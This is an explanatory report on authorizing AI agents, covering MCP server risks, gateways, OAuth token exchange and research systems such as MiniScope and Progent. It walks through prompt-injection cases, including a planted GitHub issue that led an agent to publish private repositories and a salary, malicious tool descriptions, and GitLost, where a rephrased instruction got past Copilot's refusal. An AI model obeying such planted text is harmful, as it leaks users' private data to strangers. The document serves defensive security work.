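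At launch, the extension supported only one identity provider, Okta, which calls the feature Cross App Access. The supported clients were Claude, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported the extension on the service side, and Slack was adding it. In September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation described the extension's use with Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. Microsoft's Entra was not supported at launch, so a company that keeps its agents in Entra should confirm that it works with the extension before planning around it.

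According to the announcement, approved servers will connect automatically the first time an employee signs in. This is convenient, but it can give an agent access to services it doesn't need. If the accounts department is approved for seven services, an invoice agent that needs only two may get all seven when it runs in a clerk's application. Archestra says the extension lets a company decide which servers each application may contact. A company should use that control to allow the agent's application fewer servers than its employees have.

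The procedure also starts with a person's sign-in, so it suits an agent that works with the clerk during the day. A nightly job needs another arrangement, such as a client credentials grant, which lets the agent authenticate as itself.

### What the protocol leaves to the organization

OAuth can confirm that the agent has connected to the finance company's server and that the clerk agreed, but neither OAuth nor a listing in a public catalogue shows that the server is honest or well written. Skverer found unofficial catalogues with more than 16,000 MCP servers in 2025, far more than anyone is likely to have reviewed carefully.

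A dishonest server can influence the agent before the agent uses any of the server's tools. Christian Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, points out that tool descriptions go straight into the model's context, the text it works from. The currency converter's description could include an instruction to read the supplier list first and send it with each request. If the model obeys, the finance server receives a properly authorized request for supplier records, and the converter receives the list, even though both servers have checked their tokens correctly. Several servers usually share one context, so approving a new server can affect the safety of those already connected. Attackers can also place instructions in the data that an honest server returns, as researchers demonstrated with GitHub's server.

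A server can also change its tool descriptions after the company has approved it. MCP includes notifications for such changes because honest developers often add and improve tools. The July revision lets servers state how long a client may keep its copy of the tool list, which saves repeated downloads but does not require anyone to review changes. A new description could therefore reach the agent without review the next time its client fetches the list.

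A valid token doesn't show that a particular action is correct. An agent with permission to draft payments can draft one for the right amount or for ten times that amount. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the server's developer writes the label, and a dishonest developer can mislabel a tool.

The July revision offers a more useful mechanism for risky actions. A server can reply that it needs more information, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, says it will use this to ask the user before running a query that would delete data. A similar question might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. However, the answer comes through the agent's own software, and if that software lets the model answer, the agent could approve its own mistake. The company running the agent therefore has to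 make sure that a person answers.

### Private registries, allowlists and pinned versions

An organization can address some of these gaps by keeping a private registry of the MCP servers it has reviewed. Each entry should list the server's operator, approved version, tools and scopes, along with a contact for questions. An employee who needs a currency converter can then choose one from the registry instead of searching the web.

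The registry has little effect if people can ignore it, so the company also needs an allowlist that makes the agent's application refuse any server not on it. The allowlist should be in settings that neither the employee nor the agent can change. The company can enforce the same list for remote servers through egress rules, but a local server may not need a network connection to read files, so the company also has to control which programs the agent can install.

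Approving a server by name is not enough, since its code can change under the same name. For a local server, the company can pin the version so that the machine runs only the release somebody reviewed. It can also record the release's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and refuse any copy with a different hash. But security fixes then don't arrive until somebody reviews the new release and changes the pin, so a pinned server that nobody maintains may become more dangerous than one that updates automatically.

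The company can't pin a remote server, because the operator decides what code the server runs. But the company can save the tool descriptions it approved and block any tool whose description or inputs have changed. This would catch new instructions aimed at the model, but not the tool in Zhou and Zhang's example, which began forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and inputs. If a remote server handles sensitive data, the company depends on the operator's honesty and their contract.

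### What a gateway can see

A gateway is a server that sits between agents and the MCP servers they use. It can hide tools, block calls and record every connection in one log. If the finance server offers 25 tools and the invoice agent needs only three, the gateway can pass on just those three. This limits the agent to those tools only if it has no other route to the finance system. An agent that can contact the finance server directly with its own token can bypass the gateway, so the finance server or the company's network should refuse connections that don't come through the gateway.

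Since July 2026, clients have had to put the kind of request and the tool's name in each call's headers, the short lines that precede its contents. A gateway can therefore block a tool that changes bank details without reading the contents. But the headers don't show a payment's amount or recipient, so the gateway would have to read the contents too to enforce a limit of €5,000. It should also check that the headers and contents name the same tool. Otherwise, if the server follows the contents, a harmless name in the header could get a forbidden call past the gateway.

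Some gateways also hold the credentials for the servers behind them, so the agent's workspace contains only a credential for the gateway. This would have kept the Railway token out of the Cursor agent's reach. But it gives thieves another place to find many credentials together, and a fault in the gateway can stop every agent at once. Where the service allows it, an administrator should restrict each stored credential so that it works only from the gateway's address, as Okta did for Drift.

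A gateway may also lag behind the protocol. The open-source MCP Gateway Registry's *Connection Method* page lists Client ID Metadata Documents as "coming soon", although they have been a recommended method in MCP since November 2025. Until then, a company using that gateway can register its few approved clients in advance. This takes some manual work, but it ranks above the other methods in MCP's order of preference and avoids leaving registration open to unknown clients.

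## GitHub's agents and the mixing of private and public data

An agent can publish private data through an approved connection even when its token is valid and the MCP server is trustworthy. Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated this in May 2025 on GitHub, where many companies keep public and private code under one account.

GitHub stores code in repositories, each holding one project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository's pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and can usually open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. Only people with permission can see a private repository.

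### From a public issue to a private salary

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an ordinary setup in which a user had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server. The user's account had several private repositories and a public one with a simple Pacman game. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works on the user's account, so the agent could read the private repositories too.

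The researchers opened an issue on the game's public repository and put instructions for an agent in it. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the researchers' issue, followed the instructions and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the game's repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

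The token permitted every request the agent made, so checking its audience or expiry wouldn't have stopped the attack. The attackers never held a credential for the account. Invariant Labs therefore says the flaw isn't in the server's code and GitHub can't fix it by patching the server.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect many people choose "always allow" instead. Even someone who reads each request could miss the problem, because opening one of your own private files looks harmless and the damage happens only later, when the agent publishes the contents.

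This was one demonstration on accounts set up for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work. Invariant Labs also sells software to prevent such attacks. But the demonstration needed no unusual settings, only an account with both public and private repositories and a user who had stopped checking.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, who traced the AI Village email to Rob Pike, has a name for the combination that made this possible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

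- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads text that an attacker could have written;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data away.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that GitHub's MCP server meets all three conditions by itself, because it reads private repositories, reads issues from strangers and submits pull requests. In other cases the three conditions may come from separate tools, such as a mailbox, a document store and a browser, which different administrators may have approved.

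An attacker needs all three conditions, so removing any one prevents this kind of theft. Measuring an agent's reach by counting its permitted actions does not reveal the danger, because the count treats each action separately. An agent that can only read private files, read public issues and post public comments has a very small reach, but it can still publish every private file it can read.

The common controls remove different conditions:

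| Control | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one public repository | Access to private data | The agent can still post spam or bad code there |
| Token for one private repository | Most text from strangers, and public places on GitHub to post | Strangers' text can arrive through web pages or other tools |
| Read-only access | The way out through GitHub | The agent can send data through the web or another tool |
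| Ban on public writing | The way out through public comments and pull requests | The agent can still damage private repositories |
| Separate agents for private and public work | Private data for the public agent; public writing for the private one | The private agent can leak if it can pass text to the public one |

Neither read-only access nor a ban on public writing will keep private data from leaking unless the agent's outbound network requests are also limited. An agent that can send a request to any web address can leak private text by putting it in the address.

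Invariant Labs recommends restricting an agent to the repositories it needs, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid for many jobs. As an alternative, it proposes a rule in the software between the agent and GitHub. Once the agent has used one repository, the rule blocks calls to any other for the rest of the session. With this rule in place, the agent in the Pacman attack would have read the planted issue but failed to open the private repositories.

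That rule lets the agent work on any repository, but only one at a time. It protects private data only if each session starts without notes from a private repository. The rule compares the repository named in each call, so a search tool that covers many repositories at once would need a separate rule.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows separates reading from writing

In February 2026 GitHub released GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents on repositories. It builds on GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs in response to events such as someone opening an issue. A team writes instructions in ordinary language, and a compiler turns them into a job with fixed permissions. The agent can run on Claude, Codex or GitHub's Copilot.

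GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it has. The design therefore never lets the agent write to GitHub directly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run. For an agent that answers public issues, they work roughly like this:

1. Software cleans the text of the issue before the agent sees it. It removes links to unapproved websites and hidden control characters, and cuts off very long text.
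2. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions. It can read GitHub through the MCP server, but if it wants to post a comment, it can only add the comment to a list of proposed actions.
3. After the agent has finished, a second AI agent examines the proposals for leaked passwords, malicious code and breaches of policy. It has no write permission, and its only output is a pass or a fail.
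4. Fixed rules check the proposals again. The team decides which kinds of action to allow and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. The rules can also remove web addresses and tokens from the text.
5. A separate job, which has permission to post comments, publishes the one that passed.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* says step 3 runs automatically whenever a workflow has these controlled outputs. The step also looks for signs of prompt injection, and teams can add their own checks to it. However, the second agent uses the same AI engine as the first by default, so text that deceives one might deceive the other. The fixed rules in step 4 don't have this weakness, but they catch only what somebody has described in advance.

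GitHub keeps the credentials outside the agent's container. A gateway holds those for MCP servers, and a proxy adds the language model's credential to each request. GitHub admits that keeping secrets from an agent is a trade-off, because coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine. To let agents use those programs, GitHub gives them a mostly read-only view of the machine's files, with selected folders blanked out.

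A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. In strict mode, the default, the compiler also rejects workflows that give the agent write permission or use wildcards in the list of domains. But GitHub says the staged process does not protect against somebody assigning the wrong permissions when creating a credential or configuring the workflow.

### GitLost

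The security company Noma found a configuration that got past all these stages and called the attack GitLost. Levi, in *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026, lists four features of the workflow:

- it started when someone or something assigned an issue;
- it read the issue's title and body;
- it posted a comment in reply;
- it had read access to other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

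Noma's researchers opened an issue on a public repository, worded as a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched README files, which describe a project to its users, from one public and one private repository, and the workflow posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the agent also tried a third repository, which was public but had no README.

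According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), Copilot at first refused the planted instruction, which stood alone. It complied after the researchers added a single linking word, apparently because the instruction then looked like part of a task already under way.

Noma used its own repositories, and the leaked file was a test file. The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but does not measure how many organizations have a workflow with all four features. Noma sells security products for agents, but it published the issue and the record of the run, so others can check what happened.

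Most of GitHub's protections probably worked as designed:

- The agent had read-only permissions, but reading was all it needed to do in the private repository.
- Posting a comment was an action the team had allowed, and one comment was within any reasonable limit.
- The firewall had no reason to intervene, because the data left through GitHub itself.
- A rule that removes passwords and tokens would not notice an ordinary paragraph from a README.

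That leaves the second AI agent, which either was not running or approved the comment. It might have detected that a reply to a stranger included text from another repository. But quoting a README in a comment is normal on GitHub, and the quoted text doesn't show whether it came from a private repository.

### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, it did not think a code change could fix the problem and instead proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. In July, The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added the note or answered questions from the news site The Register.

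GitHub had already described a more promising fix in March, when it said it would add controls "in the coming months" based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of the person who wrote a post. The first kind could stop the workflow from posting publicly after the agent had read a private repository. The second could keep a stranger's issue away from an agent with private access. Either would have prevented GitLost if the team had turned it on, so Noma's pessimism about a fix looks excessive. Software can record which repositories an agent has read, even though no filter can reliably recognize every planted instruction.

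### Defaults, an unsafe choice or permissions judged singly

The defaults seem to deserve little of the blame. GitHub gives the agent minimal read-only permissions, and the note Noma proposed suggests that the wider access came from a key somebody had shared between repositories. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that workflows started by a pull request ignore forks (other people's copies of the code) unless the team allows them. That default keeps out many strangers' proposals but doesn't affect issues, which strangers are supposed to be able to write.

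Expert Insights emphasizes the configuration and calls the workflow over-permissioned. This is fair, because whoever set it up let an agent that answers the public read the organization's private code. Assigning issues automatically also removed a point at which an employee might have read the request first.

But the mistake would have been easy to make. Reading other repositories helps an agent understand how a company's programs fit together, and "read-only" sounds cautious. The workflow exists to answer issues, and it normally starts when a stranger opens one. A reviewer who considered each setting separately could reasonably approve all four. Levi makes a similar point in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, describing a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from, and relating it to the lethal trifecta.

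The administrator's choice was therefore the immediate cause, but it was hard to see because the review process covered permissions one at a time. Least privilege, as most organizations apply it, has the same weakness. They check whether the task needs each permission, and a task that involves answering public questions about private code does need all three parts of the trifecta.

GitHub's separation of reading from writing does not solve this either. It protects the repository from unauthorized changes, but the job that posts the comment publishes any text that passes the checks. An agent that can only read can still send data out if another program posts its answers, so secrecy depends on what the whole workflow can do.

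The compiler could reject, or at least flag, a workflow that combines public input, public output and access to other repositories. It already rejects some risky settings, but it may not be able to determine which repositories a key covers, so GitHub might have to check that when the workflow runs.

### What it costs to keep private and public work apart

The strictest arrangement is to give each repository its own agent, with a token for that repository only. Suppose a company has three public repositories and nine private ones. An agent that can read all 12 and comment on the public ones creates 9 × 3 = 27 routes by which the contents of a private repository could reach a public one. With a separate agent for each repository, there are no such routes, provided the agents can't pass text to each other.

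But some useful work involves several repositories. If the company changes a function in a private library, somebody has to update every program that uses it. One agent could do this in an afternoon if it could see all nine private repositories. With single-repository tokens, a person has to explain the change to each agent and check that their changes work together. An agent limited to a public repository also can't discover that a customer's bug comes from the private library.

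Using two agents would avoid much of this drawback. The first reads and answers public issues but cannot access private code. The second can read all 12 repositories but write only to the private ones, and its egress rules prevent it from sending data elsewhere. There is still no route for an automatic leak, and the second agent can use the private code to investigate a public bug report. A planted instruction could still lead the second agent to propose a harmful change, so someone should review its pull requests before the company merges them.

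When the second agent finds the cause of a customer's bug, a person still has to decide what to tell the customer and post the reply. If the company receives 40 public issues a month and six of them involve private code, an employee has to write or approve six replies. That seems like little work for a company with valuable private code. It would be much more for a company whose support work depends mainly on private information, such as the details of each customer's account.

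A company that cannot accept the delay could let one agent do both jobs and require approval for each public comment. The approval screen should show the proposed text and list the private repositories the agent has read in that session, because a reviewer cannot tell from the text alone where its contents came from.

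## Proposals for granting access task by task

Giving private and public work to separate agents fixes each agent's permissions before it starts. Fixed permissions suit the invoice agent, which needs the same 4 permissions every day rather than the shared account's 40. They suit a general office assistant less well, because a clerk might ask it to check an order in the morning and reschedule a meeting in the afternoon. If the assistant always has the permissions for both tasks, it can also change her calendar while it is reading a stranger's invoice.

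Several research groups want to set permissions separately for each task. To do that, software has to work out which permissions each task needs. The systems the agent contacts also have to verify who granted those permissions, which gets harder when one agent passes work to another.

### How MiniScope chooses the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The program calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan for a task, so no language model chooses them.

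MiniScope determines what each scope permits from the services' public documentation, which lists the scopes that each API method (an operation that a program can request) accepts. If scope B permits every method that scope A does and some others, MiniScope places A beneath B. Repeating this for every scope produces one or more trees, with the broadest scopes at the top.

Calculating the order of scopes from the methods they permit is more reliable than judging by their names. Google Calendar's scope for reading events sounds broader than its scope for reading events on calendars the user owns, but the first permits fewer methods. MiniScope compares only methods, so it doesn't account for cases where a scope with fewer methods covers more of the user's data.

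Several combinations of scopes can often cover the same plan. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch of the tree. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the variables are whole numbers:

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*) over all scopes *v*

subject to Σ *x*(*v*) ≥ 1, for every call in the plan, over the scopes *v* that permit that call

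Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of methods the scope permits. The condition ensures that, for each call, at least one selected scope permits it.

Suppose the invoice agent's finance system offers four scopes. The agent needs to read purchase orders, read supplier records and create draft payments:

| Scope | Methods it permits | Needed methods among them |
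|---|---|---|
| Orders | 4 | Read purchase orders |
| Suppliers | 5 | Read supplier records |
| Purchasing overview | 6 | Read purchase orders; read supplier records |
| Payment drafts | 2 | Create draft payments |

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would give Orders, Suppliers and Payment drafts, with a total weight of 4 + 5 + 2 = 11. The sufficient set with the lowest total weight is Purchasing overview and Payment drafts, at 6 + 2 = 8. Even that set permits eight methods when the agent needs three, because the solver can only choose among the scopes a service offers. If a service's only scope permits everything, the solver can't narrow the agent's access.

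The result also depends on the cost assigned to each scope. If the cost is the number of methods a scope permits, a scope that can change bank details gets the same cost as one that can read a calendar, provided both permit the same number. A developer can assign higher costs to dangerous scopes, but then someone has to judge how dangerous each scope is. Two different sets may also have the same cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu's group does not discuss whether the best set is unique. If one set lets the agent export the supplier list and another with the same cost lets it delete drafts, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

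### When MiniScope asks, and where it keeps the credentials

An agent starts with no permissions in MiniScope. A request from the clerk then goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts a plan of the calls it expects to make and submits it.
2. MiniScope calculates the scopes the plan needs in each service and compares them with those the clerk has already granted.
3. If the plan needs more, MiniScope shows her each additional scope with the service's own description. She can choose "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow".
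4. The agent receives a session token, which it attaches to each call.
5. MiniScope intercepts the call and checks it against the permissions linked to that token. If they cover it, MiniScope attaches the clerk's real credential and forwards the call. If not, the agent gets an error.

The reusable credential stays with MiniScope. An agent that prints its settings or searches its files finds only the session token, which the services don't accept. But MiniScope becomes a valuable target, as any store of credentials does. It also can't protect a credential left elsewhere, like the Railway token in PocketOS's files.

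Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent has permission to read mail, but its revised plan also includes sending and deleting, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. She can refuse, but the attack fails only if she notices that a reply shouldn't require deletion.

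If she had previously chosen "Always allow" for full access, she would see no request. MiniScope keeps existing grants when it solves for a new task, so a permission from last month doesn't count as an addition. *CreepScope* (2026) says more generally that authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over an agent's lifetime "are different properties".

MiniScope also doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted method wrongly. If the clerk allows the agent to send mail, it can send Bob a summary meant for Alice. Zhu's group accepts this to avoid asking people about every recipient, but suggests that a stricter version could also check the details of each call.

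### What the MiniScope tests measured

The tests used the real scopes and methods of ten applications: four from Google (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Storage), two from Microsoft (Outlook and its calendar), Slack, Dropbox, Notion and Zoom. Each application has between 32 and 247 methods. The users' requests were generated by a language model, because few records of real requests are public. Some requests needed one method, some needed several methods in one application, and some involved several applications.

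The MiniScope paper compared its system with three baselines: an agent with no permission checks, one that needed permission for each individual method, and one that relied on a language model to choose the scopes. Given the same plans and lists of scopes, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's result in 70% to 83% of cases, while two open models matched it in 20% to 34%. The errors included sets of scopes that were too broad and sets that didn't cover the plan.

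This comparison favours MiniScope because its own solver supplied the correct answers. The size of the errors is more informative. GPT-5's selections permitted on average 3% to 12% more methods than the solver's, depending on the type of request. For requests across several applications, the open model Qwen3's selections permitted more than twice as many methods as the solver's. A company using a strong model would therefore often get a nearly minimal set of methods, but with no guarantee for the next request.

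The solver is also fast. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took, not counting the time people spent answering prompts. For requests across several applications, the average time rose from 4.91 seconds to 5.23, compared with 20.50 when GPT-5 chose the scopes. The extra call to GPT-5 cost about $0.063 per request.

Zhu's group also used the solver to check connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connection requested scopes that permitted 12 methods when 5 would have been enough. An administrator could do the same calculation before approving an integration, without running the rest of MiniScope.

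The burden on users is less certain. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At those rates, a clerk who makes 20 requests a day would answer about 4 to 12 prompts a day. No people took part, so the simulation can't show whether the clerk would still read the prompts in the third month. The group also didn't measure how often attacks succeed against MiniScope.

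### Progent's rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests its system against attacks. The system writes rules that cover individual tool calls and the values the agent supplies in them. A rule for the invoice agent could allow a draft payment only if the recipient is supplier 118 and the amount is at most €1,900. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

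Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes the first set from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. For the invoice agent, the first rules might let it read one invoice and the matching order, and draft one payment. After the agent reads the order, the model can propose limiting the payment to the supplier and amount in the order.

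A planted instruction could influence these proposals, so Progent doesn't trust the model to say whether a change is safe. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A(P′)* the set under the proposed rules, Progent checks whether

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold, to look for any call that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. It applies the change automatically if there is no such call; otherwise, the change needs approval. If text in the invoice caused the model to add a rule that allows changing bank details, that would therefore lead to an approval request.

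Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o in two collections of simulated tasks. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, which has ten other scenarios. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

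These results came from a setting that approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check restricted nothing. The improvement came from the rules the model wrote and Progent's strict enforcement of them. Keeping the first set of rules unchanged had already reduced AgentDojo's rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

The approvals also seemed manageable, since only 6% of proposed changes were expansions. But the AgentDojo setup allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, which probably kept that share low. Allowing them by default would be risky for a company, since read-only permissions did not prevent the GitLost leak.

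Progent also doesn't examine what the agent writes in its answer to the user, and it can't yet interpret clicks on a screen, so it wouldn't protect an invoice agent working on a supplier's website. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and that an update based on a malicious tool result could loosen the rules. The second criticism concerned an earlier version of Progent. The current version doesn't loosen rules without approval, though a careless approver could still allow it.

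### Later work on rules for tool calls

Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks where the sensitive values in a call come from and keeps calls within a budget. A company could use such a check to allow payments only to supplier account numbers taken from the finance system, not to numbers printed on invoices.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth is too coarse for agents because a scope permits an operation regardless of its details. The paper proposes PAuth, which derives the permitted details from the wording of the task. In the paper's own tests, on AgentDojo and a separate OpenClaw setup, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. These results may not hold for vague requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for too much.

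The same survey says the field has no agreed way to compare these systems. It recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, work for users and delay as well as blocked attacks. MiniScope, for example, measured permissions and prompts, while Progent concentrated on attacks, so nobody can tell from their papers which would serve a particular office better.

Most organizations can't rely on their existing software to check agents' tool calls either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but didn't, by default, authorize each tool call.

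### Authenticated delegation and its three tokens

Even a correct set of permissions is of little use if the finance system can't tell who granted it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that an agent present three tokens:

- The **user's ID token** identifies the clerk. Her identity provider already issues one when she signs in to many services.
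- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The **delegation token** states that this clerk has authorized this agent, for what purpose and until when. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, and the clerk signs it.

The finance system checks the signature, confirms that the references match, and then compares the request with the delegation's scope. Matching the references stops a thief from using the clerk's delegation with a different agent. The delegation token can also include the location for checking whether the clerk has revoked it.

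Describing the agent's limits can also prevent honest mistakes. South's group describes an agent that uses a doctor's login on a medical portal but can read only text. The portal shows it a specialist's video, and the agent makes a diagnosis without using the video. If the portal had a description of this limit, it could have a person review the video.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a list of folders. They prefer to enforce resource limits, because a computer can check a folder's name more reliably than the meaning of a task. The clerk could still describe what she wants in ordinary language. A model would turn her description into a list of folders, and she would correct the list before it took effect.

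This is a design, and the group leaves testing that translation to later work. The clerk's signature is another obstacle because it requires her to have her own private key, which the finance system must be able to verify, and few office workers have one. In practice, it is easier for the company's authorization server to sign on her behalf.

### Token exchange for the invoice agent

An existing standard allows this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, defines how software can trade one token for another. The invoice agent's software sends the authorization server a token that represents the clerk and one that represents the agent. It also names the system it wants to use and the scopes it needs. If the company's rules allow the request, the server returns a new token with these fields:

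| Field | Value for the invoice agent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The clerk | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | The invoice agent | The agent that is acting |
| aud | The finance system | The only system that should accept the token |
| scope | Read purchase orders, read supplier records, create draft payments | What the agent may do |
| exp | 10:15, if issued at 10:00 | When the token stops working |

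The agent needs a separate exchange for its fourth permission, reading the invoice folder, because that folder is in the document store. Both logs can then record that the agent acted for the clerk, much as happens with Microsoft's delegated access within Entra.

The standard also supports impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk. A company should therefore check that its authorization server includes the act field and that the finance system records it.

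The exchange is only as trustworthy as the agent's own token. If the software proves its identity with a stored secret, anyone who copies the secret can pose as the agent. Workload identity avoids this with cryptographic proof of which program is running. The platform that starts the program confirms its identity and issues a short-lived credential, so the company doesn't have to keep a permanent secret in the workspace. The proof doesn't show that the program is behaving well, since an agent that follows a planted instruction is still the same program.

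### Adding a second agent

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to match invoices with orders. The second agent should receive only permissions that the first one has and chooses to pass on. If *H* is the set the first agent holds and *D* the set it tries to delegate, the second agent gets

*H* ∩ *D*

The invoice agent holds three permissions in the finance system. It tries to pass on permission to read purchase orders and contracts, perhaps because a planted instruction mentioned contracts. It can't read contracts itself, so the overlap contains only permission to read purchase orders. If the matching agent delegates to a third agent, the same calculation applies, so the permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

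In token exchange, the authorization server is responsible for enforcing this rule. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that instead build the rule into the token, using a type called a Macaroon. A Macaroon's holder can add restrictions before passing it on but cannot remove earlier ones.

The act field can also record the chain, listing the matching agent as the current actor and the invoice agent in a second act field nested inside it. Without the nested field, the finance system's log would show only that the matching agent acted for the clerk, who may never have heard of it. An investigator looking into a suspicious request couldn't tell which agent had passed on the work, or which other requests to examine.

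Recording the names doesn't prove the history, though. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are listed only for information, and the finance system must not use them to decide about access. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, which differ in whether the chain is only declared or can be verified, and in how much of it the receiving system sees. A vendor may not want to tell every customer's systems which subcontractors its agents use, but a customer investigating an incident will need those names.

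When an agent's access is revoked, the agents further down the chain must lose the access they got through it. If the clerk withdraws the invoice agent's access at 10:00, the matching agent may still have a valid token. Suppose each token lasts 15 minutes and the authorization server accepts any unexpired token in an exchange. The invoice agent could obtain a token for the matching agent just before 10:15, and the matching agent could obtain one for a third agent just before 10:30, which would let the third agent keep working until almost 10:45. The server can prevent this by checking at each exchange that the clerk's original grant is still in force, and by never letting a new token expire later than the one it came from.

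Cancelling everything further down the chain can be wrong too, because the matching agent might also work for a buyer in another department whose permission is still valid. VERA, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, revokes one link at a time and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as an independent chain of authorization leads to it. The company should then make sure that the agent can use the remaining authorization only for that buyer's work.

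### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several drafts that address these gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) covers agents and workloads that act for people across company boundaries. It separates three identities that systems often confuse: the registered application, the person whose authority it uses and the agent that is acting. It also lets a token include the type of actor it names, and uses existing methods to bind the token to a key, so that proof of which program is running can accompany proof of the clerk's consent.

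*OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a March draft, proposes a separate field to record each time one agent passes some of its permissions to another. The June text, *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), presents this field as an addition to the act field. Prasad's group published its own proposal for chains the same month. These overlapping drafts may merge, change or disappear. An IETF draft is valid for at most six months unless its authors renew it, and the IETF says to cite one only as "work in progress".

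The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper has so far led only to a summary of industry's replies. The OpenID Foundation's 2025 paper proposes tokens that name both the person and the agent, but it is a discussion of the problem, not a specification that two products could follow.

A company can therefore use token exchange for one person and one agent today, if its identity provider and other systems support it. For longer chains, it would have to rely on one vendor's format, or write its own and expect to replace it. Keeping the chain short is simpler. The invoice agent could do the matching itself, unless the second agent needs permissions the first shouldn't have.

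### When nobody knows in advance what a task needs

All of these systems work best when somebody can describe the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that when a person delegates authority to an agent, the agent's plan is often incomplete. The invoice agent may discover only after opening an invoice that the invoice refers to a contract, so nobody could have listed that contract beforehand.

One proposal is to start with a small grant and let the agent request more permission during the task. MiniScope does this when the plan changes, Progent does it when the rules expand, and MCP lets a client request more scope. But an attacker can also trigger these requests. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that has to follow a to-do list in an email. The list legitimately requires it to post a summary on Slack, while a later email tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests for more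 permission begin with text in an email, so the person approving them should see that text and not just the name of a scope.

At night, when no clerk can answer, the agent has to put that invoice aside and continue with the others. This delay is acceptable for payments due in 30 days but not for outage response.

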